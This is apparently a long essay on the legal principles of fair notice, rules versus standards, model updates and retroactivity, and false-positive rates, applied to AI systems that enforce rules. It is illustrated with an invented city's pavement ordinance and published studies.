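A rule that is clear on its own can become unclear when it is applied alongside others. Many platforms and AI providers publish lists of principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied how models apply such lists. They had models derive principles that might explain people's choices between two AI responses, then apply those principles to new pairs.

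When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured only 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement was noise, since a single model agreed with itself only about 81% of the time when the researchers repeated the question. The rest seems to come from differences in how the models interpreted the words.

The researchers also compared two ways of applying a whole list. Either a model read all the principles and chose a response, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods also agreed 73% of the time, although they used the same list. Better-written principles raised agreement to 78%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution has to be judged together with whatever applies it, because a list alone does not determine what to do when its principles conflict.

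The same gap affects people. If a platform promises both to "protect newsworthy content" and to "remove graphic violence", a photographer with pictures from a war zone can understand each promise and still not know whether she may post them. The platform should say which principle prevails, and an assessor should test the rules together, using cases where they conflict.

*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Hall and Paschal, 2026) examines real disputes, whereas the readers in the studies above gave verdicts because a researcher asked for them. Hall and Paschal collected 10,000 sets of contract rules from Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people bet on future events. A contract's rules determine who wins, and bettors sometimes contest the outcome. Hall and Paschal had a language model grade the rules for ten kinds of flaw, then trained a second model to predict disputes from those grades.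 Given one contract that ended in a dispute and one that did not, the second model identified the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts with the worst overall grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

Three flaws stood out: a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or organization counts, and no named source to settle the matter. A drafter can check for all three in a few minutes. "Unreasonably obstruct" has the first flaw, and the rule would also have the third if the city didn't say whose measurement is final.

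Hall and Paschal caution that events that are hard to call may also be hard to write rules for, in which case better wording would prevent fewer disputes than their figures suggest. They also note that the training data of the model that graded the contracts may have included information about some of the disputes. They plan to test the method on contracts whose outcome nobody yet knows.

### Ask the people who must follow the rule

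An operator can run a rule past a few models to see whether they interpret it the same way. This takes little effort, and disagreement is a useful warning that the rule may be unclear. But agreement among models does not show that people have fair notice.

Models can share a reading that most people would not think of. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules broadly. Suppose five models agree that a shop sign hanging at head height "obstructs the pavement", while most shopkeepers assume that the rule is about things on the ground. The entropy of the models' answers is 0, but their reading would still surprise most shopkeepers. The moderate correlation that Dong and colleagues found also suggests that agreement among models is an imperfect guide to agreement among people, since simulated raters only partly reproduced the disagreements of real ones.

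A model also has an easier task than a shopkeeper. The researcher gives it the rule and a full description of the case, and it only has to apply one to the other. The shopkeeper has to find the rule, remember it and apply it while deciding which stand to buy.

An operator should therefore test important rules on people, and the legal cases can help it decide which people. The decision in Grayned depended on the setting in which the rule applied. McCarl mentions a later ruling that upheld a regulation on military exports partly because it addressed a small group of sophisticated businessmen. In Papachristou, by contrast, the Supreme Court assumed that poor people and average householders would not understand the vagrancy laws even if they read them. So the city should ask shopkeepers, including those who speak English as a second language, about its pavement rule, and a platform for teenagers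 should ask teenagers. The raters should see only what the operator publishes, because internal guidance would help them understand the rule but is not available to anyone else it applies to.

Testing a rule's clarity can be inexpensive. Dong and colleagues paid each participant $6 to judge 20 cases under two policies, which took most of them under 20 minutes. At that rate, the city could pay 30 shopkeepers a total of $180 to compare two wordings.

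The operator should look at the individual cases as well as the average. A rule with a good average score can still be very unclear for one kind of case, as the campground's rule was for the naked camper. The operator can also use these results to decide what the system may do by itself. The city might let its AI enforcer send a fine automatically only for the kinds of obstruction that at least nine in ten shopkeepers recognized as forbidden. Where the shopkeepers were split, as they were over the café tables, the city should rewrite the rule before it fines anyone.

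## Choose between precise rules and open standards

When a city tells shopkeepers "do not unreasonably obstruct the pavement", an inspector or a judge decides what that requires later, when looking at a particular stand. Legal scholars call this kind of instruction a standard. If shopkeepers disagree about what the phrase means, the city can replace it with what scholars call a rule, such as "leave 1.5 metres clear". The city then decides what is required before anyone puts out a stand, but it may lose something by doing so.

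Precise rules give the wrong result in some cases. In an alley with a pavement 1.4 metres wide, a single flowerpot breaks the 1.5-metre rule even if nobody walks there, while outside a railway station at rush hour 1.5 metres is far too little. The standard gets both cases right if someone sensible applies it. But that person has to visit the street and think, and until then shopkeepers have to guess the verdict. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, criticizes the US Supreme Court for relying on standards, because they give lower-court judges so much discretion that outcomes are often inconsistent.

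### What each choice costs

The city has to study wheelchairs, prams and crowds before it can write the 1.5-metre rule. It only has to agree on a phrase to write the standard, but inspectors then repeat part of that study every time they look at a stand. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, shows why the choice between the two depends heavily on how often officials and the public will have to apply the law.

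In simple form, let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. Over n cases, the rule costs R + rn and the standard costs S + sn. If the standard costs more to apply, the rule is cheaper overall when

n > (R − S)/(s − r).

Suppose the rule costs $200,000 to write and $5 per case to apply. The standard costs $20,000 to write and $50 per case to apply, because an inspector must weigh each case. The rule is cheaper in total only if there are more than 4,000 cases (180,000/45). If an AI system can apply the standard for $6 per case, that threshold rises to 180,000 cases.

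| Cases | Rule | Standard applied by inspectors | Standard applied by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $205,000 | $70,000 | $26,000 |
| 4,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 | $44,000 |
| 50,000 | $450,000 | $2,520,000 | $320,000 |
| 180,000 | $1,100,000 | $9,020,000 | $1,100,000 |

A city that expects 50,000 cases would once have saved about $2 million by writing a rule, but would now lose $130,000. AI can also make rules cheaper to write, for example by testing a draft on thousands of hypothetical streets. If that cut the cost of writing the rule to $60,000, the break-even point would fall to 40,000 cases, and the rule would again be slightly cheaper than a standard. Cheap application removes most of the financial advantage that rules used to have, but it doesn't prove that standards are better value.

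These sums leave out the shopkeepers' costs. Kaplow counts the costs to people who must follow the law as well as the costs to officials. Suppose the city has 10,000 businesses, and each spends an extra $20 in time or advice to find out what "unreasonably" means. The total is $200,000, more than the $130,000 that the city saves. Kaplow adds that when people can cheaply work out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

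Cheap enforcement therefore does not help a florist decide which stand to buy. Fair notice has long been a central argument for rules, and the case for rules depends more on it now that they save less public money.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that the uncertainty of standards becomes less of a disadvantage as legal search and prediction improve. If a chatbot can tell the florist for a few cents how the city will judge her stand, she avoids most of the extra $20. Whether she then has fair notice depends on how far she can rely on the answer.

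### Microdirectives

A rule can be simple or detailed. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when officials supply the detail. The city could publish a different clearance for each of 30 types of street, with separate figures for rush hour. An AI enforcer could apply the whole table as easily as a single number, and a shopkeeper could look up the clearance for her own address.

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, take this idea to its limit. In their proposal, lawmakers set a goal, such as keeping pavements passable, and machines translate it into a "vast catalog of simple commands" for every possible situation. When someone faces a legal choice, the machine sends them the command that fits, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. The florist might get a message at 8 a.m. telling her to keep her stand less than 60 centimetres deep until the schoolchildren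 have gone past. The message is as definite as a rule and fits her street as closely as a standard would, so Casey and Niblett expect the trade-off between rules and standards to disappear.

The proposal is easier to build now than it was in 2015. Busch (2026), in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, considers how AI agents, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for their users, could support laws tailored to individuals. The florist's agent could query the city's system about her stand every morning, so she wouldn't have to remember to. Toivonen, Ketola and Haapio (2025), in *Transforming Norms*, ask what good a law is if the people subject to it don't know it exists. A message that arrives just before they act seems to solve that problem.

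### Asking the enforcer in advance

Being able to get a clear answer from the enforcer within seconds seems to give a person fair notice only if the enforcer keeps to that answer. Suppose the florist sends the city's assistant the measurements of a stand, and it replies that the stand is allowed. She buys it for $3,000. A month later the camera system fines her because a shadow makes the stand look wider than it is. If the city can insist on the fine, the assistant's answer was only a prediction of what the city would do, and she bore the risk that it was wrong.

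An answer should therefore bind the operator. The US Internal Revenue Service already does this with private letter rulings, which generally bind it towards the taxpayer who asked, provided that the taxpayer described the facts accurately and then acted as described. Under the same condition, a shopkeeper who got approval for a narrow stand could not rely on it to put out a wide one.

Answers must also last long enough to plan around. The florist learns from the 8 a.m. message what to do that morning, but it doesn't help her choose a stand that she will use for five years. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI systems could produce rules faster than people can learn them, and argues that rules which adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires and would amount to arbitrary power. This is a fair description of a command that changes daily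 and that only one person sees, but it seems too strong for a variable speed limit on a motorway, which changes with the traffic yet applies to every driver who passes the sign.

A model can also change its answer when nobody has changed the policy. Clifford and colleagues questioned one model repeatedly, and it sometimes did this. The operator should therefore store each answer and honour it for a stated period, so that the florist can rely on it instead of getting a new answer each time she asks.

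People in the same position should get the same answer. If the assistant approves one florist's stand and rejects an identical one across the road, neither florist can tell whether the pavements differ or whether somebody at the city dislikes one of them. A public rule would let anyone spot the difference. Personalized law makes the comparison harder because it deliberately takes individual traits into account. A lower speed limit for new drivers is personalized too, but easy to defend because everyone knows which trait matters and what difference it makes. The operator should publish its answers, without names, and the facts that can change them. A city that answers 50,000 questions a year can't expect anyone to read them all, so it should also summarize the patterns.

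*Complying with Microdirectives* (2023) describes a future in which people receive legal instructions all day from a system that nobody can explain, and prosecutors use any instruction a person ignored as evidence against that person. People would stop asking questions if the answers could be used against them. An operator that wants people to ask should keep their questions out of its enforcement files.

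### Leaving people to judge

Microdirectives would also remove people's need to use their own judgement, which some philosophers consider a loss. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, defended standards in a lecture published by the British Academy (2011). In New Zealand, where he learned to drive, some roads had "Limited Speed Zone" signs. The signs gave no number, and drivers had to choose a speed that suited the circumstances.

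Hayek thought such laws left people at the mercy of officials. He wrote that the rule of law's decline could be traced through the spread of vague formulas such as "reasonableness". Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, replies that the sign does guide drivers, because it prompts them to check the weather and the road and adjust their speed. Standards can also direct people's thinking to a particular question. Under a ban on "degrading" treatment, prison officials have to consider whether a punishment degrades prisoners, a narrower question than whether it is a good idea. Waldron concludes that standards respect people's dignity and capacity to act as much as rules do.

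This is an advantage on the pavement. A shopkeeper who asks herself whether a wheelchair could get past may notice a loose paving slab that no rule mentions. If she waits for the morning's message, she has less reason to look for such hazards.

A standard trusts people to work out what it requires, but they can think carefully and still be fined. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, acknowledges that people may apply a standard to themselves in one way while officials apply it in another. He concludes that standards work best where there is good reason to expect the two to match, and worst where there is good reason not to. A Montana court convicted a driver of going too fast at 80 miles per hour on a hilly country road, but the conviction was overturned in 1998 because the state's traffic laws gave no guidance about what speed was appropriate. Other American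 courts have upheld speed standards where drivers had ordinary speed limits for comparison, even on roads that are hard to classify, such as one that resembles a city street at some hours and a rural highway at others.

An operator can test whether its AI enforcer meets Waldron's condition by showing the same cases to the system and to the people who must follow the standard. If shopkeepers and the system agree about 95 stands out of 100, the standard may work well. If they agree about only 60, shopkeepers often can't predict the system's decisions, and the city should write a precise rule instead. Agreement among the shopkeepers isn't enough, because they may all expect a decision that the system doesn't make.

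### Standards applied out of sight

People can't learn to anticipate an enforcer's judgement if they never see its decisions. Law professor Jonathan Hafetz makes this point about US drone strikes in Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards*. The State Department's legal adviser set out the legal framework for the strikes in a 2010 speech. In 2013 the government added that, outside areas of active hostilities, it would strike only if it was nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt. The public could read these standards but couldn't see how officials applied them to an actual strike, or even whom they counted as a civilian.

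The government later published estimates of how many combatants and noncombatants it had killed in drone strikes. Victims and campaign groups disputed the numbers, but the government gave no details of individual cases. Hafetz contrasts this with detention at Guantánamo Bay, where courts heard prisoners' challenges and gradually clarified whom the government could hold. He suggests similar review of drone strikes, especially through lawsuits after a strike, though courts had so far refused to hear such challenges.

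If a platform bans "harassment" and publishes only the number of posts it removed, its users likewise can't tell whether it would remove a sarcastic post about a politician.

A standard can also hide that nobody is enforcing it. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) studies governments that can't always afford to enforce their laws. If a shop leaves only 1 metre clear under the 1.5-metre rule and never gets a fine, its neighbours learn that the city isn't enforcing it. Under the standard, they can't tell whether the city did nothing or found the stand reasonable, so they may keep complying. That may suit the city, but residents lose an easy way to check whether it treats everyone alike.

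### How a model turns a standard into a rule

Suppose the city drops its 40% guideline and trains a model on 5,000 photographs that inspectors have judged "reasonable" or "unreasonable". The model learns what Denvir and colleagues call the "latent rules" in those judgements. The engineers fix the result for every future photograph when they train the model and set its threshold. An inspector could decide that a large stand was reasonable on the day of a street festival, but the model would give it the same score as on any other day because it has no information about the festival.

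In effect, the city now has a rule, because its content is set before shopkeepers act, but they can read only the standard. They face both the uncertainty of a standard and the rigidity of a rule, the opposite of what Casey and Niblett promised.

A language model that reads the ordinance and a description of the street comes closer to applying a standard, because it can consider the festival if somebody mentions it. But it still applies its own unpublished interpretation of "unreasonably".

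The city could tell the system to judge every stand on its merits and never settle on a fixed measurement. Higher courts sometimes give lower courts similar instructions. According to Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification*, such instructions help a standard fit unusual cases, but they also make judging less transparent and create only the appearance of uniformity. An AI enforcer instructed this way would probably still favour some kinds of stand over others, and the city would find it harder to admit this.

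An unpublished rule that a model has learned can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Fagan (2022) argues in *The Un-Modeled World* that machine learning works well in stable areas of law and makes mistakes where people keep changing what they do. He compares it to a Go program that would lose to a champion if the rules changed, until it was retrained. Today's language models handle novelty better than the systems of 2022, but a classifier trained before shops began putting parcel lockers outside would still have no sound basis for judging the lockers.

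The city can look for such a rule by editing photographs and watching how the score changes. If the city finds that inspectors have always tolerated stands below knee height, the council can adopt that as a published exception if it thinks they were right. If the council disagrees, the engineers need to retrain the model.

### Choosing a design

A published rule works best for conduct that is common, easy to measure and much the same from case to case, such as speeding. People can check their own conduct against the limit, and outsiders can check whether the enforcer applied it correctly. The city can add a safe harbour so that the rule punishes fewer harmless cases. A business that leaves 1.5 metres clear would then never be in breach, and one that leaves less would be fined only if an inspector found that it actually obstructed the pavement. Cautious shopkeepers would know they were safe,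 and the owner of the harmless flowerpot in the alley would not be fined.

Harassment is harder to capture in a rule. A list of forbidden insults would miss new ones and catch people who quote old ones to complain about them. A standard with published examples works better here, provided the examples are real decisions from both sides of the line, with reasons. Even then, people can end up applying the examples instead of the standard. Waldron warns that as court rulings on degrading treatment accumulate, officials are tempted to check the list of banned practices instead of asking whether a practice is degrading. He et al. point out that courts can also draw on records of why lawmakers passed a law, and that the methods used to train AI on written principles largely lack an equivalent. A platform can create one by writing down the purpose of its standard and giving the same explanation to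 its users and its model.

Binding advance rulings are most useful to people who must spend money before they know how the enforcer will judge them. The florist with $3,000 to spend would gladly wait a week for one, but someone posting a comment would not. Rulings require staff with the authority to bind the operator, and a spammer could probe the rules by submitting a thousand versions of an advertisement until one was approved. The operator can limit the number of questions and answer only those about what it forbids, not how it detects breaches.

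Cases that are rare, serious or unlike anything the system has seen are better decided by humans. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that AI should support human judges rather than replicate everything they do. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Kolt quotes, thinks that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, we should in principle accept it as a judge. He may be right about the quality of the reasoning, but whoever applies a standard to a new kind of case also decides what the law will mean, and the public can hold an official responsible for that decision.

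People are slower than machines and often inconsistent. At $50 a case, sending all 50,000 cases to inspectors would cost the city $2.5 million, but sending only the 500 hardest would cost $25,000. The inspectors should publish their reasons, so that the next shopkeeper who wants a similar stand can find out how the rules apply to it before she buys it.

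## Control changes to the rules and the model

A shopkeeper can plan around a published rule only if it will still apply when she acts. Suppose the invented city publishes its 40% limit in January, and a florist buys a stand that covers 38% of the pavement. In March the city lowers the limit to 35%. Once it has told her and given her time to adjust, it may fine her for putting the stand out, but not for having done so in January, when she was obeying the rule.

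A backdated fine can't guide a shopkeeper, since she can't go back and trim her stand. It would also make every other rule less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts John Locke's worry about people who live at the mercy of a ruler's "sudden thoughts" and don't know what they can count on. If the city can backdate one limit, a shopkeeper who obeys today's limit can't be sure she won't be fined later.

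Fuller nevertheless accepted some retroactive laws. In *The Morality of Law* he imagined a state that recognizes a marriage only if the certificate carries an official stamp. The state's printing press breaks down, nobody receives any stamps, and many couples marry without having heard of the requirement. The legislature later passes a retroactive law that makes their marriages valid, which repairs the state's failure to publicize the stamp rule and to make compliance possible.

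The U.S. Supreme Court considered a real law of this kind in *Randall v. Kreiger* (1874). An agent had sold a married couple's land in Minnesota, but the wife's authorization was defective under the strict law on married women. A later statute cured the defect. Her husband left her his whole estate, including the money from the sale, and she then claimed a widow's share of the land as well. The court held that the statute had validated the sale.

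Governments can also abuse retroactive cures. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) refused to describe as law the system of a dictatorship that "habitually cures its legal irregularities, even the grossest, by retroactive statutes". After Hitler had dozens of people killed in the purge of 1934, his government excused itself by passing a law that declared the killings lawful. The stamp law, by contrast, spared couples the consequences of the state's mistake.

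An operator can apply the same distinction. If the city finds that its model fined dark stands by mistake, it should cancel those fines, even though this changes the outcome of old cases. But if it wrongly fined stands that covered 38% in January, it may not backdate the 35% limit to justify those fines.

### Courts and updated models

Operators could reply that courts often change the law retroactively. When the US Supreme Court adopts a new reading of the Constitution, it applies that reading to every pending case, including cases about earlier events. After the Court ruled in 2015 that states must let same-sex couples marry, courts had to consider whether some couples' marriages had legally begun years earlier.

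Judges traditionally justify this by saying they only discover what the law meant all along. Even if that explanation is wrong, a court has to decide the dispute in front of it under one reading or the other. Both sides can argue for the reading they prefer, the judges give reasons, and a higher court may correct them.

Courts cannot always apply a new reading of a law to past conduct. In Bouie v. City of Columbia (1964), two Black students had refused to leave a drugstore restaurant during a sit-in. South Carolina's trespass law prohibited entering after a warning, but the state's highest court stretched it to cover staying after being asked to leave. The US Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

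Updating a model is more like changing a law than deciding a court case. The operator picks the date, and the change affects everyone at once. Nobody has brought a dispute about the word "obstruct", and no shopkeeper has had a chance to argue. The operator should therefore follow the rule for legislatures and apply new content only to later conduct. A human appeals panel that interprets the ordinance and gives reasons is closer to a court, and can apply its interpretation to the case before it. If the shopkeeper could not have foreseen that interpretation, the panel should announce it and cancel her fine.

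### Four changes that leave the text alone

The council has to vote to amend the ordinance, but the rule the system applies can change without a vote. The simplest way to change it is to move the threshold. At 0.80, the city's system issues 3,780 fines a month, some of them false positives. When a manager lowers the threshold to 0.70, the system issues 5,860, an increase of 2,080 (55%), although the ordinance and the guideline haven't changed. The totals don't show how many of the additional fines are deserved, but none of those 2,080 photographs would have led to a fine a month earlier.

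An official can also edit the guideline or the prompt. Adding "include goods that hang over the pavement" turns a florist's hanging baskets into an offence. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *CaseLaw* that minor changes to a policy's wording or presentation can alter a language model's decisions about the same content, so an edit can change decisions even when nobody intends to change the policy.

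Lu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, propose freezing the model and storing the policy in a library of past cases. The system compares a new post with these cases and gives it the label that most of those that are similar enough have. If none is similar enough, a person decides. To change the policy, staff relabel cases, add new ones or adjust how similar a match must be. A reviewer can then read the list of edits, which is much easier than comparing two trained models. The edits still change the rule, sometimes by a lot. In a test set of 50,000 posts, a policy change gave 10,000 a different label.

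Engineers may retrain the model, or the supplier may replace it. If the city rents the model over the internet, it might not notice that the supplier has switched versions.

Finally, the operator can let the system learn continuously, for example from the fines that inspectors cancel. If café owners complain more than greengrocers, inspectors will cancel more café fines, and the model will become more lenient with cafés so gradually that nobody could identify the day the rule changed.

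### How far decisions shift between versions

A newer model can get cases wrong that the old one got right, even if it is more accurate overall. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and kept the prompt the same while they changed the model. In 28.0% of cases, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as a human and its successor GPT-5 Mini did not. For the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the figure was 2.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but in 5.7% of cases it gave a wrong grade where the older version had been right.

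A more detailed prompt, which split each judgement into set questions, did not reliably help. It reduced the loss between the two GPT models to 11.5%, but raised the loss between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%. Yu and colleagues had a model classify the Gemini Flash versions' new mistakes, and it attributed a third of those made under the detailed prompt to too strict a threshold for relevance. An AI enforcer that made this mistake would apply a stricter rule even though its wording had not changed.

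These percentages can't be used to predict how many fines would change. They include changes such as a move from grade 2 to grade 3, which might not alter a yes-or-no decision like a fine. But they leave out cases that went from wrong to right, even though those corrections would also change what happens to people.

Evidence from content moderation is more reassuring. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that decisions remained highly consistent even between models from different developers. But the remaining differences followed patterns. For example, Gemma 4 labelled some posts only as sexual or figurative, while Gemini 3.5 labelled them as porn. An illustrator whose drawings fall into that group could lose many posts with little change in the overall agreement rate.

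Operators cannot easily predict which cases a new version will get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, in small open models that answered questions, solved maths problems and wrote code. No single sign worked best for every task and update. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but only as a proof of concept. For now, an operator has to run both versions on real cases and compare the results.

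A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia articles on 421 topics and counted the refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, without any announcement. Each topic had only about ten articles, so the rise reflects a few refusals, some of which may be due to chance. But refusal rates changed over time in four of the five systems. The fifth, a separate filter called OpenAI's moderation endpoint, stayed constant between published updates. This suggests that suppliers can keep a system fixed, and an operator that uses one to fine people should require its supplier to do so.

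### Systems that learn as they run

The Court of Justice of the European Union has set a strict limit on continuous learning in passenger screening. Under EU law, national units screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, using "pre-determined" criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian association's challenge to this screening, the court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI may make it impossible to find out why a program flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

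Under the judgment, the units must review the criteria regularly and update them as circumstances change, partly to reduce false positives. They must also document all the processing, and a person must check every match before a unit passes it on.

It is unclear how much machine learning the judgment allows. Some commentators call it a de facto ban. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes it as prohibiting systems that can modify the assessment without human intervention or review. That reading would allow a model that engineers train, test and then lock. But the judges' concern about opacity still applies, because a locked model can be just as hard to explain.

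The judgment covers only passenger screening, but other operators can apply its approach to updates. The invented city could collect inspectors' corrections every day but use a retrained model only after a named official has reviewed what the model changes and approved it.

### New tools and old conduct

Operators with better tools are tempted to search old records again. Suppose the city has kept two years of photographs and runs a new model on all of them. The model flags a stand that covered 55% of the pavement in January, which the old model missed because the picture was dark. It also flags the florist's 38% stand, because the engineers trained it on the new limit of 35%. The 55% stand broke the rule that applied in January, and the city has only become better at detecting it. The florist's stand broke no rule until the city changed its reading of the ordinance.

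An assessor can tell such cases apart by asking what an inspector with a tape measure and the January guideline would have concluded in January. This is harder with a standard such as "harassment". If a new model flags sarcastic posts that the old one let through, it may be better at recognizing insults or applying a broader definition. The platform wrote the standard, so it should give users the benefit of the doubt unless its published examples already covered such posts.

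Even a fine for a real breach can be unfair if it comes two years late. The owner may no longer have the evidence that part of the stand was on private land. She could also receive 200 fines at once, without having had the chance to change her behaviour after the first.

One response is to set a time limit on penalties for old posts. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that strikes can add up to a ban, but that Meta gives none for posts more than 90 days old, or more than four years old for more severe violations. These limits apply to strikes, so Meta can still remove an older post.

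Time limits alone don't prevent retroactive punishment. If a platform with a 90-day limit adopts a new rule today, it could still punish a user for a post from 60 days ago that was allowed at the time. The platform may take the post down, but it should not add a strike.

*Ligue des droits humains* restricts new searches more directly. Authorities may re-examine passengers' data after a trip only case by case and because of new circumstances. A better algorithm is not a new fact about any passenger, so it would hardly justify scanning everyone's data again. A marketplace that checks old listings for counterfeits does not face this restriction, but it should still judge each listing by the terms that applied when the seller posted it.

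### What to do before an update

An operator can control most of these changes with five measures:

1. Keep version records. Every decision should carry the version of the guideline, prompt, model and threshold that produced it. The record of each change should include the date, the reason and who approved it.
2. Run a fixed set of test cases through the old and new versions before each update, including changes that engineers consider minor.
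3. Set a limit on changed outcomes in advance. If an update exceeds it, the operator must publish a notice that explains what will change.
4. Allow a grace period before punishing anything that the old version permitted.
5. Keep the old version for appeals.

Suppose the city tests a retrained model on 2,000 photographs, with these imaginary results:

| | New model fines | New model doesn't fine |
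|---|---|---|
| Old model fined | 560 | 40 |
| Old model didn't fine | 50 | 1,350 |

Fines rise only from 600 to 610, but 90 outcomes (4.5%) change. If the city has set its limit at 1%, it must give notice. Inspectors then review the 50 photographs that would lead to a fine only under the new model. They find that 20 show stands wider than 40%, which the old model missed. The other 30 show narrow stands with hanging baskets, which the guideline doesn't cover. The city must either correct the model or ask the council to approve a rule on baskets. A cluster like this should trigger notice even if it falls below the limit, because it affects one kind of shop.

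The test set has to be large enough to detect changes that affect few cases. If an update changes 1% of outcomes, a random sample of 200 cases has a 13% chance of containing none of them (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 2,000 cases, that chance is practically zero. The operator should first run the old version twice to learn how much its answers vary without an update. The operator should also hide some of the cases from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to pass, and add new cases as shops change what they put outside.

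Difficult cases are useful for finding changes, but they don't predict the number of fines. The city can estimate that number by running both versions on last month's photographs. If it had done so before lowering the threshold, it would have seen the rise from 3,780 to 5,860 fines before anybody had to pay.

The length of the grace period should depend on how long people need to adapt. A user can stop posting a newly banned phrase the same day, while a florist may need months to replace a $3,000 stand. During this period, the city can run the new version in the background and send a warning whenever the new version would issue a fine but the old one would not. Shopkeepers then learn how the change affects them, which a general notice may not make clear.

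A city should keep old versions of its model and guidelines because people may appeal after they change. If the city fined a greengrocer in February and updated the model in March, running the photograph of her stand through the new model in May would not explain her fine. The city needs the February model to reconstruct the decision and the February guideline to judge whether it was right. But if the new model measures more accurately and puts her stand at 37%, the city should cancel the fine and look for other people who paid because of the same mistake. A city that rents its model should get the supplier to agree to keep old versions available, or it may be unable to rerun past decisions.

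Rolling back a failed update also needs testing. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost the correct grade in 6.7% of cases, but moving back lost it in 21.8%.

### Urgent threats and the cost of delay

These measures take time, and attackers can exploit a delay. A platform that discovers a new kind of spam can't give spammers 60 days' notice of the signal it will use to detect them. It doesn't have to, because the signal is a method of enforcing an existing rule against spam. The platform should still test the signal for false positives, if only for an hour, and add it to its register of unpublished signals.

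Existing rules also cover many emergencies. The Oversight Board criticized Meta for failing to act quickly on two posts that showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta already banned threats of violence, so a notice period for new rules would not have delayed removal of the posts.

Sometimes a platform has no rule for a new threat, such as a dangerous stunt that teenagers have started copying. The platform can block the videos at once and publish a new rule the same day, but give no strikes for videos posted before the rule was published. The emergency rule should expire after, for example, 30 days unless the platform has tested it and confirmed it in the ordinary way by then.

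Delay can hurt people even without an emergency. If an update removes false positives, every week of waiting produces more undeserved fines, so the city should introduce it as soon as the tests are complete. A grace period for a stricter rule also hurts the people the rule protects. Suppose the city bans stands in front of wheelchair ramps for the first time, and its cameras find 500 violations a month. A two-month grace period would leave 1,000 violations unpunished. Warnings and visits from inspectors would persuade some shopkeepers to move their stands, but others would keep blocking the ramps until the fines began. A grace period of a few days is enough for a stand that someone can move in five minutes.

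## Measure whether enforcement matches the declared rule

A city can publish a clear rule, give months of notice before changing it, and still fine the wrong people. To test congruence, an assessor has to compare the system's decisions with what was on the pavement.

Enforcement can depart from the declared rule in four ways. If stands may cover at most 40% of the pavement, the system may fine a florist whose stand covers 35%, which is a false positive. It may miss a stand that covers 60%. It may fine one of two identical stands and spare the other. Or it may start fining every stand that covers 41%, as the guideline requires, after inspectors have ignored such stands for 20 years. The city has to measure each failure separately, because reducing one often makes another worse.

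### How a 1% error rate makes most fines wrong

Suppose the invented city's cameras take 200,000 photographs a month, and 2,000 of them show a real breach. At a threshold of 0.80, the system catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other photographs.

| | System fines | System doesn't fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| No breach | 1,980 | 196,020 | 198,000 |
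| Total | 3,780 | 196,220 | 200,000 |

Of the 3,780 fines, 1,980 are wrong, or 52%. This share is the false discovery rate, and it is what someone who has been fined wants to know. The supplier can still truthfully advertise the system as "99% accurate on innocent cases", because the 1,980 mistakes are only 1% of all the innocent photographs. That 1% is the false positive rate. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because the system gets 98.9% of all photographs right, while a system that never fined anybody would get 99% right.

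If b is the share of photographs that show a breach, s the share of breaches caught and f the false positive rate, the share of fines that are wrong is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb].

The result depends heavily on b. If the supplier tests the same system on a collection in which half the photographs show breaches, only 1.1% of the fines will be wrong. On the city's streets, where b is 1%, more than half of them will be. To bring the share of wrong fines down to 5% while still catching 90% of breaches, the system must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent photograph in 2,100.

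The manager who lowered the threshold to 0.70 raised the total to 5,860 fines. If the system then catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of innocent photographs, by the same arithmetic only 100 of the 2,080 extra fines are for actual breaches.

### Parking fines in the Netherlands

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which photograph parked cars, read their number plates and check whether the drivers have paid. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), estimates that scan cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines, and that more than 10% of those fines are wrong.

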